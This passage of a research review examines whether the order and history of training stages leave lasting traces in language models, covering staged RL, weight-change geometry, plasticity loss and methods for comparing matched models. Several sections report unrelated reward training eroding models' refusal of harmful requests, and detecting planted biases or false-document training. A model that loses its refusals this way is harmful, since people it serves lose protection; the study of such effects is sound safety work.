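The published configuration lists one seed, 0, and Yang and colleagues report no repeat runs. This is a serious gap because identical runs ended with very different results in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle games.

The three-domain runs partly make up for this. Twelve of them had separate stages, including the six in the table above and six more with puzzles in place of logic. Mathematics came before science in half of the twelve.

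| | Mathematics score | Science score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics before science (6 runs) | 80.5% to 84.0% | 35.9% to 39.4% |
| Science before mathematics (6 runs) | 77.0% to 79.7% | 26.3% to 32.4% |

The ranges don't overlap on either test. If order made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance that every run with mathematics before science would outscore every run with the reverse order would be 1 in 924 for each test (author's calculation). The runs may not be fully independent, because runs that begin with the same stages could have shared a checkpoint. Even so, it is fairly safe to conclude that mathematics before science was the better order for this model and these problems. Individual figures, such as the 63.8% for logic, are much less certain.

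The reported accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers measured it. The mathematics-only run reached 66.3% on MATH500 in the training curves but 82.8% in the final comparison, whereas the logic-only run's score was lower in the final comparison, at 88.1% rather than 97.7%. Comparisons within one table are still reasonable, but the apparent advantage of mixed training over logic-only training (95.4% to 88.1%) would disappear if the logic-only score were taken from the training curves.

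### Stages that did little harm

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about training in stages. They trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, science, code and logic, in that order. These are the percentages for the smaller model:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
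| None | 82.0 | 34.9 | 15.0 | 31.0 |
| SFT in stages | 71.0 | 33.2 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, a separate model for each domain | 87.4 | 51.8 | 21.6 | 44.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed | 87.0 | 50.9 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| Reinforcement learning in stages | 87.8 | 52.8 | 21.0 | 48.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning in stages left the model worse than before in every domain. The model trained with reinforcement learning in stages roughly matched four specialist models, and the results were similar for the 7-billion-parameter model.

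The authors describe the SFT result as conflict between tasks. As with Yang and colleagues' logic scores, forgetting isn't enough to explain it, because logic was trained last and its score still ended at 11%, whereas SFT on logic alone raised it to 37%.

To find out why reinforcement learning did better, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each task and compared the changes in the weights. The changes from reinforcement learning were over a hundred times smaller than those from SFT. Reinforcement learning's changes for different tasks were also almost orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. Their average cosine similarity, which is 0 for orthogonal directions and 1 for identical ones, was about 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more for SFT.

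Their explanation starts from the way GRPO computes advantages. Let $S_k$ be the change in the weights that would make response $k$ more likely. The update for one prompt is then

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k (S_k - \bar S)$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of the $S_k$. Subtracting it makes no difference because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Whatever all the responses have in common, such as their language and general style, therefore drops out, and only the differences between them affect the weights. SFT has no such cancellation, so training on one task also pushes the model towards the general style of that task's examples.

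From this they derive an upper limit on the interference between two tasks, which depends on how much the responses within a group vary. This limit is weaker evidence than the measured cosine similarities, because low variation also means small updates and slow learning on the task itself. The comparison with SFT is also not fully controlled, since SFT used different datasets and a learning rate about three times as high.

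If the changes are independent, it should be possible to train on each task separately and add the changes together, with no training order. A model merged this way kept about 94% of the specialists' performance at the smaller size and 95% at the larger. Leaving out one task's change lowered that task's score by 7.1 points on average and barely affected the others.

But one task, games such as Sudoku and mazes, did interfere with mathematics. When Zhu and colleagues merged a model trained on these games with the mathematics model, the merged model lost 4.0 points on mathematics and 6.0 on games. Yang and colleagues' puzzle domain seems to have had a similar effect, lowering mathematics scores by 3 to 4 points whichever domain was trained first.

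*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also reports little interference across mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Base, as Yang and colleagues did, but first gave it SFT on 14 million examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the SFT model on each domain. No run lowered a benchmark score in another domain by more than 0.8 points, and some raised scores substantially. Mathematics training raised the science score on GPQA from 42.7% to 58.5%, a larger gain than science training produced.

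### Why the findings differ

These results may not contradict each other, because only Yang and colleagues reversed the order. Zhu and colleagues tested only mathematics before science, which was the better order in Yang and colleagues' experiments. *To Mix or To Merge* compares mixed training with separate training followed by merging, so it has no sequence to reverse. It shows that training on mathematics doesn't damage the science ability a model has from SFT, but it doesn't test whether mathematics would damage what the model had just learned in a science stage.

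The models differ most obviously in what they could do at the start. During its first stage, Yang and colleagues' model had to learn how to reason at length and present an answer as well as the subject itself, so the first subject may have shaped habits that affected everything afterwards. The models in the other two experiments already had such habits, either from SFT or because their developers had trained them on responses from DeepSeek-R1. This is the most plausible explanation for the disagreement, but confirming it would require running both orders on a model before SFT and again after it.

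The amount and variety of data may also matter. Yang and colleagues trained their model for six or 15 passes over the same 5,000 problems. *To Mix or To Merge* used about 10,000 to 22,000 problems per domain, and 400 training steps amounted to only two to five passes (author's calculation). Repeating a small set could make a model more specialised and leave more for the next stage to undo. The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, because they also switched it off.

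### Weights that move in nearly straight lines

Research on how weights change during training gives a different reason to doubt that the path training takes matters much. This research covers verifiable rewards, which a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used saved checkpoints from such runs to fit a straight line to each weight's value against the training step. They then calculated $R^2$, the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. In all 12 of their reinforcement learning set-ups, which covered models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms, more than 70% of the weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. The probabilities the model gave to particular words also changed almost linearly. In one run, "wait" and "but" became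 steadily more likely.

An $R^2$ of 0.7 is not a very strict threshold, since a weight that wandered entirely at random would average about 0.44 (author's calculation). Successful prediction is more convincing. Wang and colleagues took the weights $W$ at two early steps, $t_0$ and $t_1$, and extended the line between them to a later step $t$:

$$W_t = W_{t_0} + \frac{t - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0})$$

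Models extrapolated along a line through steps 0 and 300 became more accurate up to about step 900, then less accurate. Alternating 20 steps of real training with 100 steps of extrapolation took the model above 38% on a competition mathematics test after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training.

The follow-up, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, uses every early checkpoint instead of just two. For each weight matrix, the method finds the one direction that accounts for most of the change so far, measures how far the matrix has moved along it at each step, and extends that movement in a straight line. Everything else counts as noise, and the method discards it. The table compares the predicted models with fully trained ones on mathematics problems:

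| Model | Share of training observed | Predicted model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 20% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

Predicting further ahead could fail badly. When Wei and colleagues used the first 50 steps of the Qwen3-8B-Base run to predict step 1,000, the predicted model's accuracy was 22.7%, far below the 73.9% the model had before any training. Observing more steps didn't always help, since predictions of step 1,000 for Qwen3-4B-Base were worse from 125 steps than from 75. The direction of training is therefore stable only for a while.

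### What a straight line implies about reward schedules

Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the straight lines. If the weights stay close to their starting values, the GRPO update is approximately

$$g \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\; v_R$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that succeed. The vector $v_R$ is the average direction that makes the starting model's successful responses more likely. It stays fixed, and the factor in front only varies between 0.5 and 2 while $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Under one fixed reward, then, training mostly keeps going in the direction it took at the start. This suggests a simple route with few turning points at which runs could part ways.

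With two rewards there are two such directions, because different responses succeed under each reward. If both directions stayed fixed, training would resemble the ray-interference model, where equal scores guaranteed equal parameters. The straight-line results are therefore some evidence against path dependence.

The trouble is that an earlier stage can change the direction of a later one. Suppose the accuracy stage moves the weights by $u$ if it comes first and by $u'$ if it comes second, and the brevity stage moves them by $v$ or $v'$. The two orders end at

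$$\theta_0 + u + v' \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta_0 + v + u'$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model. The difference between these endpoints is $(v' - v) - (u' - u)$. It can be large even if every stage follows a perfectly straight line, because the fit within a stage doesn't reveal how an earlier stage changed its direction or length.

Neither of the straight-line papers reverses the order of two rewards, so neither measures this difference. Zhu and colleagues' near-orthogonal changes don't measure it either, because each came from a separate copy of the original model, so they correspond to $u$ and $v$, not to $u'$ and $v'$. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the difference isn't always zero, since two models with the same weights would have had the same scores.

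The extrapolation experiments also use accuracy as the measure of success. A predicted model that matches a trained one on mathematics could still behave differently on other tasks, particularly because the method is designed to discard part of the change that training made to the weights.

### Different scores and matched scores

The order of training can change a model's final scores, as Yang and colleagues found. Path dependence concerns models with matched scores, so this result isn't an example of it. The mathematics-first model was better at both subjects than the science-first one, and this gap in ability could explain any other difference between them.

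*To Mix or To Merge* comes closer to a matched comparison. The researchers compared a model given mixed training with one distilled from five specialists, meaning it learned to imitate five models that were each trained on one domain. The two scored within 2.3 points of each other on each of the nine benchmarks. The researchers then asked each model to read its own reasoning on a problem and judge whether the answer was right. On average, the distilled model scored 81.0 and the mixed one 58.1, compared with 83.3 for the SFT model they both started from.

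The gap was widest on instruction following, where the mixed model scored 27.5 and the distilled one 66.5. The researchers point out that reasoning about such tasks often contains only a plan, such as to write exactly three bullet points. A model that accepts the plan as evidence will miss the error when the response has four.

Two models with nearly the same benchmark scores differed greatly in a skill that the benchmarks don't measure. The mixing of domains could be the cause, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training route, because distillation also has a different training objective and each model was judging its own answers.

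There is a cleaner pair among Yang and colleagues' runs with puzzles:

| Order | Mathematics | Science | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, puzzles, science | 81.8% | 39.4% | 18.9% |
| Puzzles, mathematics, science | 82.8% | 39.3% | 19.0% |

These two models trained on the same problems with the same rewards, ended with the same training stage, and scored within about one point of each other on every test. They would be good candidates for a test of path dependence, but Yang and colleagues report only their accuracy.

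## Do models with matched scores carry traces of different histories?

Yang and colleagues' two puzzle-trained models tied on every test, but equal accuracy doesn't show whether two models would respond alike to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* describes an experiment in which researchers produced models that scored alike, trained them all in the same way, and recorded how their behaviour changed. The models' histories differed in pretraining text, not in rewards, so this is indirect evidence about reward trajectories. It is still unusually useful because most studies of training history compare models whose scores already differ.

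### The last 1% of pretraining

Six models started from the same checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The checkpoint had been pretrained on about 49 billion tokens. Each model trained on another 500 million tokens from one of six sources: general web text, web text selected by a different filter, writing about values and how AI models should behave, safety text, mathematical web pages, or synthetic educational text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts.

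Everything after that was the same for all six models. They learned to refuse from the same SFT data, a set of 100,000 examples that included some refusals. After SFT, the web-text and safety-text models scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general capability, and the safety-text model wasn't ahead on any of them.

The researchers then used GRPO to train these two models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 1,000. A KL penalty kept each model close to its SFT version. They repeated the comparison with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The table gives averages over three seeds, and refusal is the share of harmful requests that a model declines:

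| | Web-text model | Safety-text model |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor: correct answers | 59.4% | 58.7% |
| Greatest common divisor: refusal lost | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Countdown: correct answers | 40.0% | 39.8% |
| Countdown: refusal lost | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |

Neither reward was related to safety, so the loss of refusal was a side effect. On the first task, the web-text model lost nearly three times as much refusal as the safety-text model, although both learned the arithmetic equally well and their accuracy curves overlapped. The two runs therefore had almost the same reward trajectory and the same final score, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have seen the difference.

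Path dependence predicts this pattern, in which models start from the same point and reach matched scores but behave differently. But their training diverged before reinforcement learning began, when they were trained on different text. The result therefore shows that a model's training history can affect its behaviour, but not that its reward history does.

Most of the study's experiments used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO trains a model on fixed pairs of responses, making the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Under DPO, refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web-text model and 24.0 in the safety-text model. It fell by 37.8 in a model without the extra 500 million tokens of pretraining, so any additional pretraining seems to help a little.

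In the one seed that the researchers checked, DPO changed the weights of both models by about 0.17% per layer, so a smaller weight change doesn't explain why the safety-text model kept its refusals. The internal direction that other work has linked to refusal didn't cleanly separate the models either, so the mechanism is still unknown.

### How close was the match?

The match in capability is weak because the safety-text model scored only 24.8% after SFT on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. That is about what guessing would give, and two models that both guess will get similar scores whatever their training histories.

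The six models' refusal rates were also not quite equal after SFT. None differed significantly from the safety-text model's, but three seeds are too few to detect small differences, and a joint test of all six gave F = 3.3 (p ≈ 0.04, author's calculation). The inequality matters less for the main pair, because the web-text model refused slightly more at the start (89.5% compared with 88.2%) and still refused less at the end.

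A more serious concern is that the three seeds covered SFT and everything after it, but not the 500-million-token window. Each branch went through that window once, and chance could have favoured one of them. Two further results make this unlikely. The researchers built a second safety-text model that saw the safety corpus once instead of 2.3 times, and it kept most of the protection. They also repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, a different open model, where the web-text version lost 25.3 points under DPO and the safety-text version 10.5. (The Pythia models were less well matched, with refusal rates of 84.3% and 79.6% after SFT.)

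### Safety text first or last

The writing about values contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the explicit wording of refusals doesn't explain the effect. Of the other sources, only the synthetic educational text helped noticeably, and its benefit was uneven across the three sets of harmful requests.

The order of the text mattered as much as its content. The researchers trained two more models on the same 500 million tokens of filtered web text and the same 500 million tokens of safety text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each then lost under DPO:

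| Harmful requests from | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The average loss was 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 when it came first (author's calculation). A model trained on the safety text and then on 500 million tokens of web text was no better protected than one never trained on the safety text.

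This is the study's nearest equivalent to reversing a reward schedule, because the two models differed only in the order of their training material. It is less complete than the main comparison. The paper gives only the losses for this pair, not the refusal rates before DPO, so it is unclear how well the two were matched. The researchers also didn't repeat the test with GRPO.

The effect faded as the window became a smaller part of the model's training. When the window of 500 million tokens was about 1% of the preceding pretraining, the safety-text model lost 9.1 fewer points than the web-text model under DPO. At 0.1%, the difference was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds. At 0.0125%, after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the difference was about 0.5 points.

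Part of this decline could be a ceiling effect, because the models trained on 4 trillion tokens still refused nearly every AdvBench request after DPO. But the researchers also shortened the window while keeping the original 49-billion-token checkpoint. A window of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none, so window size does seem to matter.

The safety text preserved a general readiness to refuse. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests that look risky but are mostly harmless, the safety-text model's refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web-text model's. On the harmful XSTest requests, the difference was almost the same, at 13.2 points. Classifier scores for the harmfulness of the models' responses showed at most a weak difference. The safety-text model was therefore more cautious, but not clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless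 ones.

The trace may also be narrow, affecting some behaviours but not others. The researchers tested the models for flattery and for stated values. The models' ranking for flattery changed with the scoring method, and their stated values showed no consistent pattern.

### Copies with different rewards

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the histories differed in the rewards themselves. The design comes from research on learned helplessness, in which two dogs received identical electric shocks but only one could stop them. Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B and a game in which the model answers A or B twice.

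In the first experiment, one copy in each pair usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new version of the game with unfamiliar answer tokens. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers averaged 4.02 points more reward than their twins over the course of training, and were ahead in all eight pairs.

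The twins had practised very different answers by then, which could explain much of this. Another set of copies imitated the first group's answers without receiving the rewards and gained nearly as much. In a second experiment, Schulz therefore trained both copies in each pair on the same written answers in the same order, and gave each copy two rewards in every batch of eight games. One copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's went to games chosen regardless of the answers.

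This time the new task had three options and three turns, and both copies learned it by imitation. Over the first eight updates, the copy with consistent rewards improved by 8.67 points more than the other copy, and it did better in all 16 pairs. It also started 2.92 points ahead, so the copies weren't exactly matched, and the head start could have affected how fast they learned.

In the first experiment, however, some copies learned faster despite starting behind. Schulz approximated each copy's response to training with a linear model built from the copy's weights before the new task began. The model has two parts, the copy's starting answers and the effect of a training step on those answers. Giving both twins the same training-step effect removed almost all of the predicted advantage. The trace was therefore in how the copies would respond to training and wasn't visible in their current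 answers.

This result compares a history of rewards that teach a rule with a history of pure noise, whereas an accuracy-first run and a brevity-first run both have informative rewards throughout. Schulz also leaves open whether the rewards need to depend on the answers at all, or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect. The advantage was only in speed, since both groups in the first experiment reached the same performance after 16 updates.

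*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compares two ways of reaching the same final value of $\beta$, the DPO coefficient that controls how far the model can move from its reference model. One set of runs used $\beta = 0.01$ for 200 steps, while the other used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. Over five seeds, the second set ended with a lower average score on logic, −0.12 compared with +0.29.

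The paper interprets this as path dependence, but the second route was also twice as long. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would show whether the extra training alone caused the decline. The models also had different final scores, so they aren't matched.

### Features left over from earlier data

An older experiment suggests how an early phase of training could have a lasting effect. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 2,500 epochs (passes through the data). They altered the training data for the first 1,000 epochs and used the full, correct data for the remaining 1,500.

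There were three alterations. One began with a small part of the dataset and gradually added the rest. Another began with every label wrong and corrected a fixed number after each epoch. The third did the same, but drew new wrong labels each time. These are the error rates at the end of training:

| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
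| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Small dataset, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four classifiers fit the training images almost perfectly, but the one that started with a small dataset made over 50% more errors on new images than the one trained on unaltered data. Its test accuracy levelled off well before training ended, even though it was still training on good data.

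These classifiers match only on their training scores, which could hardly have differed much because the training errors are so close to zero. A developer who compared their scores on held-out images would have noticed the difference. The experiment doesn't show what differences would remain between classifiers that also matched on held-out images.

Igl and colleagues propose that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned instead of learning new ones. If these "legacy features" are useful but not ideal for the later data, the network keeps them and generalises worse. If they are useless, it replaces them, with little harm. Early training should therefore do the most harm when it produces features that only partly suit the later data.

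They tested this by training on altered data for 700 epochs, then on the full, correct data for another 800. To measure how useful the early features were, they froze the network after the first phase and retrained only its last layer on the correct data. Early features that gave about 60% accuracy in this test led to a marked drop in the final result, while those that gave about 30% hardly affected it. The affected networks also relied on more features than the others, as one would expect if each feature was less general.

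The remedy was to train a new network to copy the old one's answers on the training images. The new network was never given the true labels, but it matched the test accuracy of a classifier trained on unaltered data. The old network's answers on those images were therefore sound, and the flaw was in the features that produced them.

Igl and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. They periodically distilled a game-playing agent into a fresh network and continued training with that network. In Climber, a game with randomly generated levels, this improved the agent's results on new levels but not on the training levels. Two agents could therefore have similar training rewards but perform differently on new levels, although the repeated distillation was part of the training in this case.

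Developers can't use a fresh network for a language model without repeating its pretraining. The nearest equivalent would be to distil the finished policy into a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. This may be why the distilled model in *To Mix or To Merge* was better at judging its own reasoning than the model with mixed training.

### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

Reinforcement learning agents can also become stuck because of their early experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define this primacy bias as a tendency to overfit initial experiences in a way that damages later learning. In an extreme demonstration, they updated an agent 100,000 times on just 100 steps of experience from a simulated four-legged robot. The agent still hadn't recovered after nearly a million further steps of normal training.

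When Nikishin and colleagues gave the stored experience of another failing agent to a newly initialised one, the new agent quickly learned to run well, so the later experience didn't cause the failure. To fix this, they periodically reset the last layers of the network while keeping the stored experience, which improved average results for three algorithms.

Later researchers classify this as a form of plasticity loss, a reduced ability to learn from new data. In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) doubt that repeated updates on early data are the main cause. Agents that make few updates per step can lose plasticity too, so the repetition probably amplifies an existing problem.

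Researchers have therefore turned to what happens inside the network. Some neurons become dormant, meaning their average activity falls below a small fraction of the average for their layer. Weights can also grow so large that training becomes unstable. Which of these changes cause the loss and which only accompany it is unclear. Dormant neurons don't explain the results of Igl and colleagues well, because networks whose early features were almost useless recovered better than those whose features were partly useful.

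Language models trained with GRPO should be less vulnerable to most of these problems. GRPO normally discards old responses, so it doesn't keep training on the earliest ones. It also doesn't train a separate network to predict future rewards, and the shifting targets of such networks are another suspected cause. Weight growth also seems unlikely, because reinforcement learning changed the weights little in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

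However, on-policy training does not always protect a model from the effects of shifting data. Klein and colleagues describe a study of PPO, the method GRPO developed from, in which performance on both training and test tasks fell as the data shifted more.

### How SFT shapes later reinforcement learning

More direct evidence for language models comes from the stage just before reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers often choose the SFT checkpoint with the highest score, expecting it to give the best final model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this expectation by training hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, first with SFT and then with GRPO.

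In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Eight epochs on the same SFT examples gave a higher score than two epochs before GRPO but a lower score after it. Training on the shortest examples also raised scores quickly at first but led to worse final results. On Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT on repeated examples substantially improved the score before GRPO but reduced it afterwards.

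SFT scores were still informative. When Kang and colleagues varied the number of examples and epochs, the rank correlation between scores before and after GRPO was 0.75 for the Llama model and 0.78 for Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Two other measures of the SFT models predicted scores after GRPO better. The correlations were 0.94 and 0.90 for loss on held-out SFT examples, and 0.95 and 0.92 for a measure called Pass@64.

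Pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ responses to a problem is correct. If a model writes $n$ responses to a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

An example shows why this predicts the effect of GRPO better than accuracy does. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and another has a 50% chance of solving each one. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but Pass@64 is 50% for the first and almost 100% for the second. If GRPO samples eight responses per problem, the first model's responses to a problem are always all correct or all wrong, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Fewer than 1% of the second model's groups are all correct or all wrong (author's calculation).

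Matched models can therefore respond very differently to later training because their histories left them with different distributions of success, a difference that a single average score doesn't show. In such cases, a better measurement taken at the same moment would reveal the trace.

Some traces are harder to find. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares models that reached the same accuracy by SFT or by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides the student on the student's own responses. The two kinds of model responded very differently to the same later reinforcement learning. Their average entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, overlapped, so neither accuracy nor average entropy would have distinguished them.

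Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also affects what a model forgets later. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One had been briefly trained with reinforcement learning on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The other had received an SFT warm-up on WebShop, household tasks (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments, but not on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

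Each version then went through 150 steps of reinforcement learning on one type of task, with three seeds. The table shows success rates on other tasks before and after this training:

| Reinforcement learning on | Tested on | Without SFT warm-up | With SFT warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
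| WebShop | Sokoban | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |

The warm-up reduced forgetting on the tasks it included but increased forgetting on Sokoban, which it left out. The WebShop and ALFWorld examples were the model's own attempts, including failures, so simply training on a task seems to have protected the model's performance on it.

The two versions started within about four points of each other on the tasks in the table, so they were only roughly matched. The losses on Sokoban are only four or five points. For a sixth comparison, WebShop performance after training on ALFWorld, the paper reports two different results for each version, but in both cases the version with the warm-up lost less.

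### Would the first reward or the last leave the stronger trace?

These findings suggest different answers about whether the first or last reward has more influence in accuracy-first and brevity-first runs. The first reward should have more influence if the models keep their early features, as the image classifiers did. But if they behave like the model in the safety-text experiment, which lost its protection when web text followed the safety text, the last reward should have more.

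The safety-text experiment is probably closer to real reward schedules. The image classifiers and the simulated robot started with random weights, so their early data determined which features they had to build on. A language model begins reinforcement learning with many features from pretraining, and Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob showed that a reward can work by selecting among behaviours the model already has. A later reward could then reverse much of that selection without the model learning anything new.

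One finding from the safety-text study is unlikely to carry over to reinforcement learning, though. The effect there shrank as the window's share of all training tokens fell, and by that measure almost any reward stage would be too small to matter. But GRPO on just 4,000 arithmetic problems lowered the web-text model's refusal by 16.9 points, so token count is a poor guide to how much a stage of reinforcement learning can change behaviour.

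The legacy-feature hypothesis also suggests that an early reward might still have a lasting effect if it teaches a method that is useful but not ideal for the next reward. For example, a brevity-first model might learn shortcuts that solve familiar problems in a few lines, and keep them during the accuracy stage because they usually work. It could then tie with an accuracy-first model on ordinary problems but do worse on unusual ones. An early reward for correct formatting should leave less of a trace, because formatting has little to do with how the model solves a problem.

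## How can behaviour be measured beyond the rewards?

No finite set of tests covers everything a language model could do, so two matched models can always differ in ways nobody tested. Anyone making a claim about their "overall behaviour" therefore has to specify a range of prompts and a list of measures. For example, an experiment can support the claim that two models refuse equally often, to within five points, on 1,000 particular requests, but not the broader claim that they behave the same.

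The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice of measure. *Taxi* (2026) counts how often AI agents take each kind of action when checking reports of security flaws in code, then compares the counts. The similarity was 0.58 between two different models working on the same report, but only 0.29 for one model working on two different reports. Unless both models get the same prompts, the comparison will mostly measure differences between the prompts. Action counts can also miss differences in the agents' conclusions, because models that reached opposite verdicts on a report had usually investigated it in much the same way.

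### The rewards themselves, and how many prompts to use

The easiest measures use data the developer already has. A table of how often the rewards occur together would have distinguished models A and B, which tied on both averages. The longest responses and the lowest scores show extremes that can be missed in an average. But these measures only cover qualities that some reward already scores.

For anything else, the experimenter has to collect new responses, and the number of prompts limits how small a difference they can detect. If a model shows some behaviour on a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of that share is

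$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

for a rate of 50% and 1,000 prompts. That is 1.6 percentage points for one model. The errors of two models combine, so the standard error of the difference between them is 2.2 points, and the 95% margin is about 4.4 points either way. Giving both models the same prompts can narrow this. If they behave differently on only 20% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.4 points (author's calculation).

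Rare behaviour takes more prompts to detect. An experimenter needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 1,000 (author's calculation).

These figures assume that prompts are independent, but they often aren't. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports 1,500 automated audits for each fine-tuned model, 100 for each of 15 kinds of failure. Scores for the same kind of failure tend to be correlated. If that correlation were only 0.05, the 1,500 audits would be worth about 250 independent ones (author's calculation). Adding prompts also reduces uncertainty only about the two finished models, not about what another seed would have produced.

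### How far apart are the two policies?

One can also compare the probabilities that two policies give to the same responses, without deciding in advance which behaviour to look for. The usual measure is the KL divergence, averaged over a shared set of prompts $x$:

$$D(A \,\|\, B) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_A(y \mid x)}{\pi_B(y \mid x)}\right]$$

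To estimate the divergence, the experimenter has model A write a response $y$ to each prompt, computes the probability that each model gives to that response, and averages the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. The experimenter then repeats this with B writing the responses, because the result can depend on which model writes them. For the two equally accurate agents from the three-option model, the divergence is 0.29 if the agent that relies more on memory writes the responses and 0.14 if the other does (author's calculation).

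This measure can detect a change in probability that is too small to show up in a sample of responses, but it treats every change in probability alike. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so an average of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens. A slight preference for certain phrases, repeated throughout a long answer, can therefore outweigh the difference between an agent that searches and one that often doesn't.

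*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) measures how fine-tuning changes a model's next-token scores. It runs the fine-tuned model and its base model over ordinary web text. At every position, it subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score and lists the tokens whose scores rose most. The tokens that appear in the most lists are used to characterise the training. For example, a model trained on false documents about baking gave higher scores to "cake" in unrelated text.

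On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to roughly a third of them. The two models being compared must use the same tokenizer, as two runs from one starting model would. One could compare the accuracy-first and brevity-first models with each other and each with the original.

Other methods test whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this with whole responses, to find out which model a commercial service is really running. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) needs only the probabilities of the first token. It measures the average gap between the two sets, then shuffles the labels many times and checks how often the gap is at least as large. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often two agents choose each tool, using the squared distance between their frequencies.

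Given enough samples, a sensitive test of this kind will almost certainly find a difference between matched models, because separately trained models have different weights and so slightly different probabilities. The size of the distance is more informative than whether the test finds a difference, particularly when compared with the distance between two runs on the same schedule.

### Can a classifier tell the responses apart?

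One can also train a classifier to guess which of two models wrote a response. If it does no better than 50% on new responses, it has found no difference, though a better classifier or different prompts might reveal one.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each model they tested, trained a classifier on 10,000 of them and kept the rest for testing:

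| Task | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek | 97.1% | 20% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
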